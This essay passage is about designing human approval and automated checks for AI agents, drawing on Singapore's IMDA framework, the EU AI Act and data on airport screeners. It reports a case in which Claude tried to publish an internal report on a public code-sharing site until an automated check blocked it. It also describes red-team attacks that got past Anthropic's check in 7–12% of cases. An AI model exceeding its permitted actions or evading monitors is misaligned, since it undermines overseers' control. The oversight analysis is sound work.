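The sales manager has the authority to approve the wholesaler's discount, but the account manager knows the relevant facts. The agent should therefore ask the account manager about promises first and include the answer in the sales manager's approval prompt. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that reviewers need enough expertise to judge what they approve. It also recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs.

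### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

Claude Code's users seem to read plans more closely than requests for individual actions. IMDA recommends letting people edit a complicated plan before the agent starts, instead of only approving or rejecting it. For example, the renewals agent could list the week's 20 renewals each Monday, with the contact, the price and how old each fact is. Each account manager would correct about two of them.

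An approved plan offers little protection if the agent can depart from it. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the maximum total payment. Separate secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on how well the system works.

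More simply, the software company's email system could compare each quote's recipient and price with the approved plan and hold any quote that doesn't match.

### Testing whether people notice

A company can find out whether people read what they approve by planting test cases among the real ones. Airports routinely test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on how well they search. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which should help them spot them.

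*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats on average, far more than the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The screeners were trained, got regular feedback and knew what to look for, but searching an X-ray is also a very different task from reading a command.

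The 88% may overstate how many real weapons the screeners would catch, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

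The software company could test reviewers by planting a quote addressed to someone at the wrong company, or a discount for a customer who has already accepted the full price. The tests should resemble mistakes the agent has made. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The software must block the planted action whatever the reviewer decides, then show the reviewer what was wrong with it.

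If each of the ten account managers gets one test a month, the company has 120 results after a year. If the managers catch 60, their detection rate is 50%, give or take about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the process but not individual managers, because someone who catches 6 of 12 could have a true rate from about 21% to 79%.

Seeded tests could also measure exception reporting. A customer might agree to mention a fictitious change of ownership during an ordinary call. A week later, the company would check whether the change appeared in the CRM and delete it if it did. Enough of these tests would provide a measured figure to replace the invented 32%.

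### What should the agent do when nobody answers?

If the agent asks the account manager whether anyone promised the wholesaler a price and gets no reply for a week, it shouldn't treat the silence as permission to send the quote. The account manager may be ill, on holiday or behind on messages.

Silence also isn't a sign that nobody made a promise. Suppose 5% of customers have an unreported promise, and account managers ignore half of these questions whether or not they made one. After a silence, the chance of a promise is still 5%. It may even be higher, because an account manager who broke the pricing rules has a reason not to reply. If only a quarter of the account managers who made a promise reply, compared with half of the others, silence raises the chance to about 7%.

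A missing exception report is only weak evidence that there is no exception. If 10% of renewals have an exception and 32% of exceptions reach the agent, a renewal with no report still has a 7% chance of having an exception.

The company should therefore decide in advance what happens to unanswered requests. For the renewals agent, the rules might be:

1. Set a deadline. The request says when the agent needs an answer and what it will do without one.
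2. Ask someone else. After the deadline, the agent asks a named deputy instead of sending the same person more reminders.
3. Take only a safe step. The agent can email the wholesaler to ask who handles the renewal, but can't mention a price.
4. Record that nobody answered. The agent doesn't mark the quote as approved or reset any "last confirmed" date.
5. Slow down. If unanswered requests build up, the agent starts fewer renewals until people catch up.

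IMDA similarly recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

Waiting can also do harm, because the wholesaler's contract will end if nobody answers before 30 June. The sales manager could authorise a default for such cases, for example a one-month extension at the current price. If the contract is worth $12,000 a year, giving up the 4% increase costs $40 a month, far less than losing the customer would.

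An agent that works unattended also needs a fallback that doesn't require a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If that happens at night, the agent may have to wait until morning.

### Should a person approve each consequential action?

Supporters of individual approval want someone to be responsible for each important decision. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer can ask that person to explain the decision and change it. People can also handle cases that no automated check covers. An account manager who remembers the promise to the wholesaler can stop a quote that breaks no written rule.

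Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, but thinks the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

Critics reply that this approval is often a formality. A reviewer can satisfy the requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system, according to an article in FedScoop. Anthropic's test with planted commands supports this view, since its automated check caught far more of the commands than people did and didn't get worse as sessions got longer.

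Developers can also improve an automated check after they find a weakness. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test Anthropic's check with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic knew about. Making thousands of users more attentive would be much harder. However, Anthropic has a product to sell, and it warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

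In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked this. But such a check can't block a quote for breaking a promise that nobody recorded. Supporters of automated checks usually also want people to review a few high-stakes decisions, as Anthropic recommends for changes to live systems.

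Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm, while the blame can fall on the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

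Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green doesn't conclude that software should do the checking instead. Green wrote about government decisions, not approval prompts, but it is reasonable to demand the same evidence for a company's agents and for automated checks.

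Individual approval is most justified when a person knows something the software doesn't. But an approval prompt is a poor way to get that information. "Approve this quote?" may not remind the account manager of the promise, but a direct question about promises might. The company can ask people for facts and let software check what is already in the data, such as whether the recipient works for the right customer.

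People can be accountable for an agent's work without approving every step. The sales manager, for example, can be responsible for the agent's pricing rules, its limits and the results of the seeded tests. That seems fairer than blaming whoever approved a mistake after a hundred prompts that day.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. It gives the example of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. CodeBuddy can read files freely, but needs new permission to edit them in each session. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and can ask again about a command the user has already allowed if a new version looks suspicious.

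IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, so a person would have to approve every quote from the renewals agent. Each account manager would have about two to approve a week, which is manageable. For a support agent that sends 2,000 emails a day, approval would probably become a formality. For most agents, it therefore seems better to combine automated checks with human review of a few important decisions, although the best evidence for this comes from coding. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers miss most bad decisions, the company should reduce what the agent can do instead of adding more approval prompts.

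### What the EU and Singapore require

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it in a safe state. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

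The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Singapore's framework is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. The government published it in January 2026 and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide.

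| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but the high-risk rules don't apply yet | Guidance |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems | AI agents |
| Human approval | Two people for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Reviewers | Competence, training, authority and support | Training and expertise in the subject |
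| No answer from a person | No specific rule in Article 14, but people must be able to stop the system safely | Deny the action by default |
| Measuring reviewers | No required measure | Track override rates and response times |

Neither sets a minimum level of performance for reviewers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it doesn't require evidence that they catch its mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does too little about causes of over-reliance in a system's design and the setting where people use it.

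Technical standards could add more detail, but according to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was finished by October 2026. It covers how providers manage quality.

IMDA comes closer to asking for measured performance by recommending regular audits of whether human oversight works. It warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving everything automatically, and that short response times may be a sign of fatigue. But both measures are ambiguous. A low override rate may just mean that few actions are bad, and someone can look at a prompt for a minute and still miss the problem. The framework doesn't recommend seeded tests, which would show how many bad actions people approve.

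EU aviation rules already go further by requiring screeners at many airports who don't catch enough of the false threat images to retrain and pass a test before they screen again.
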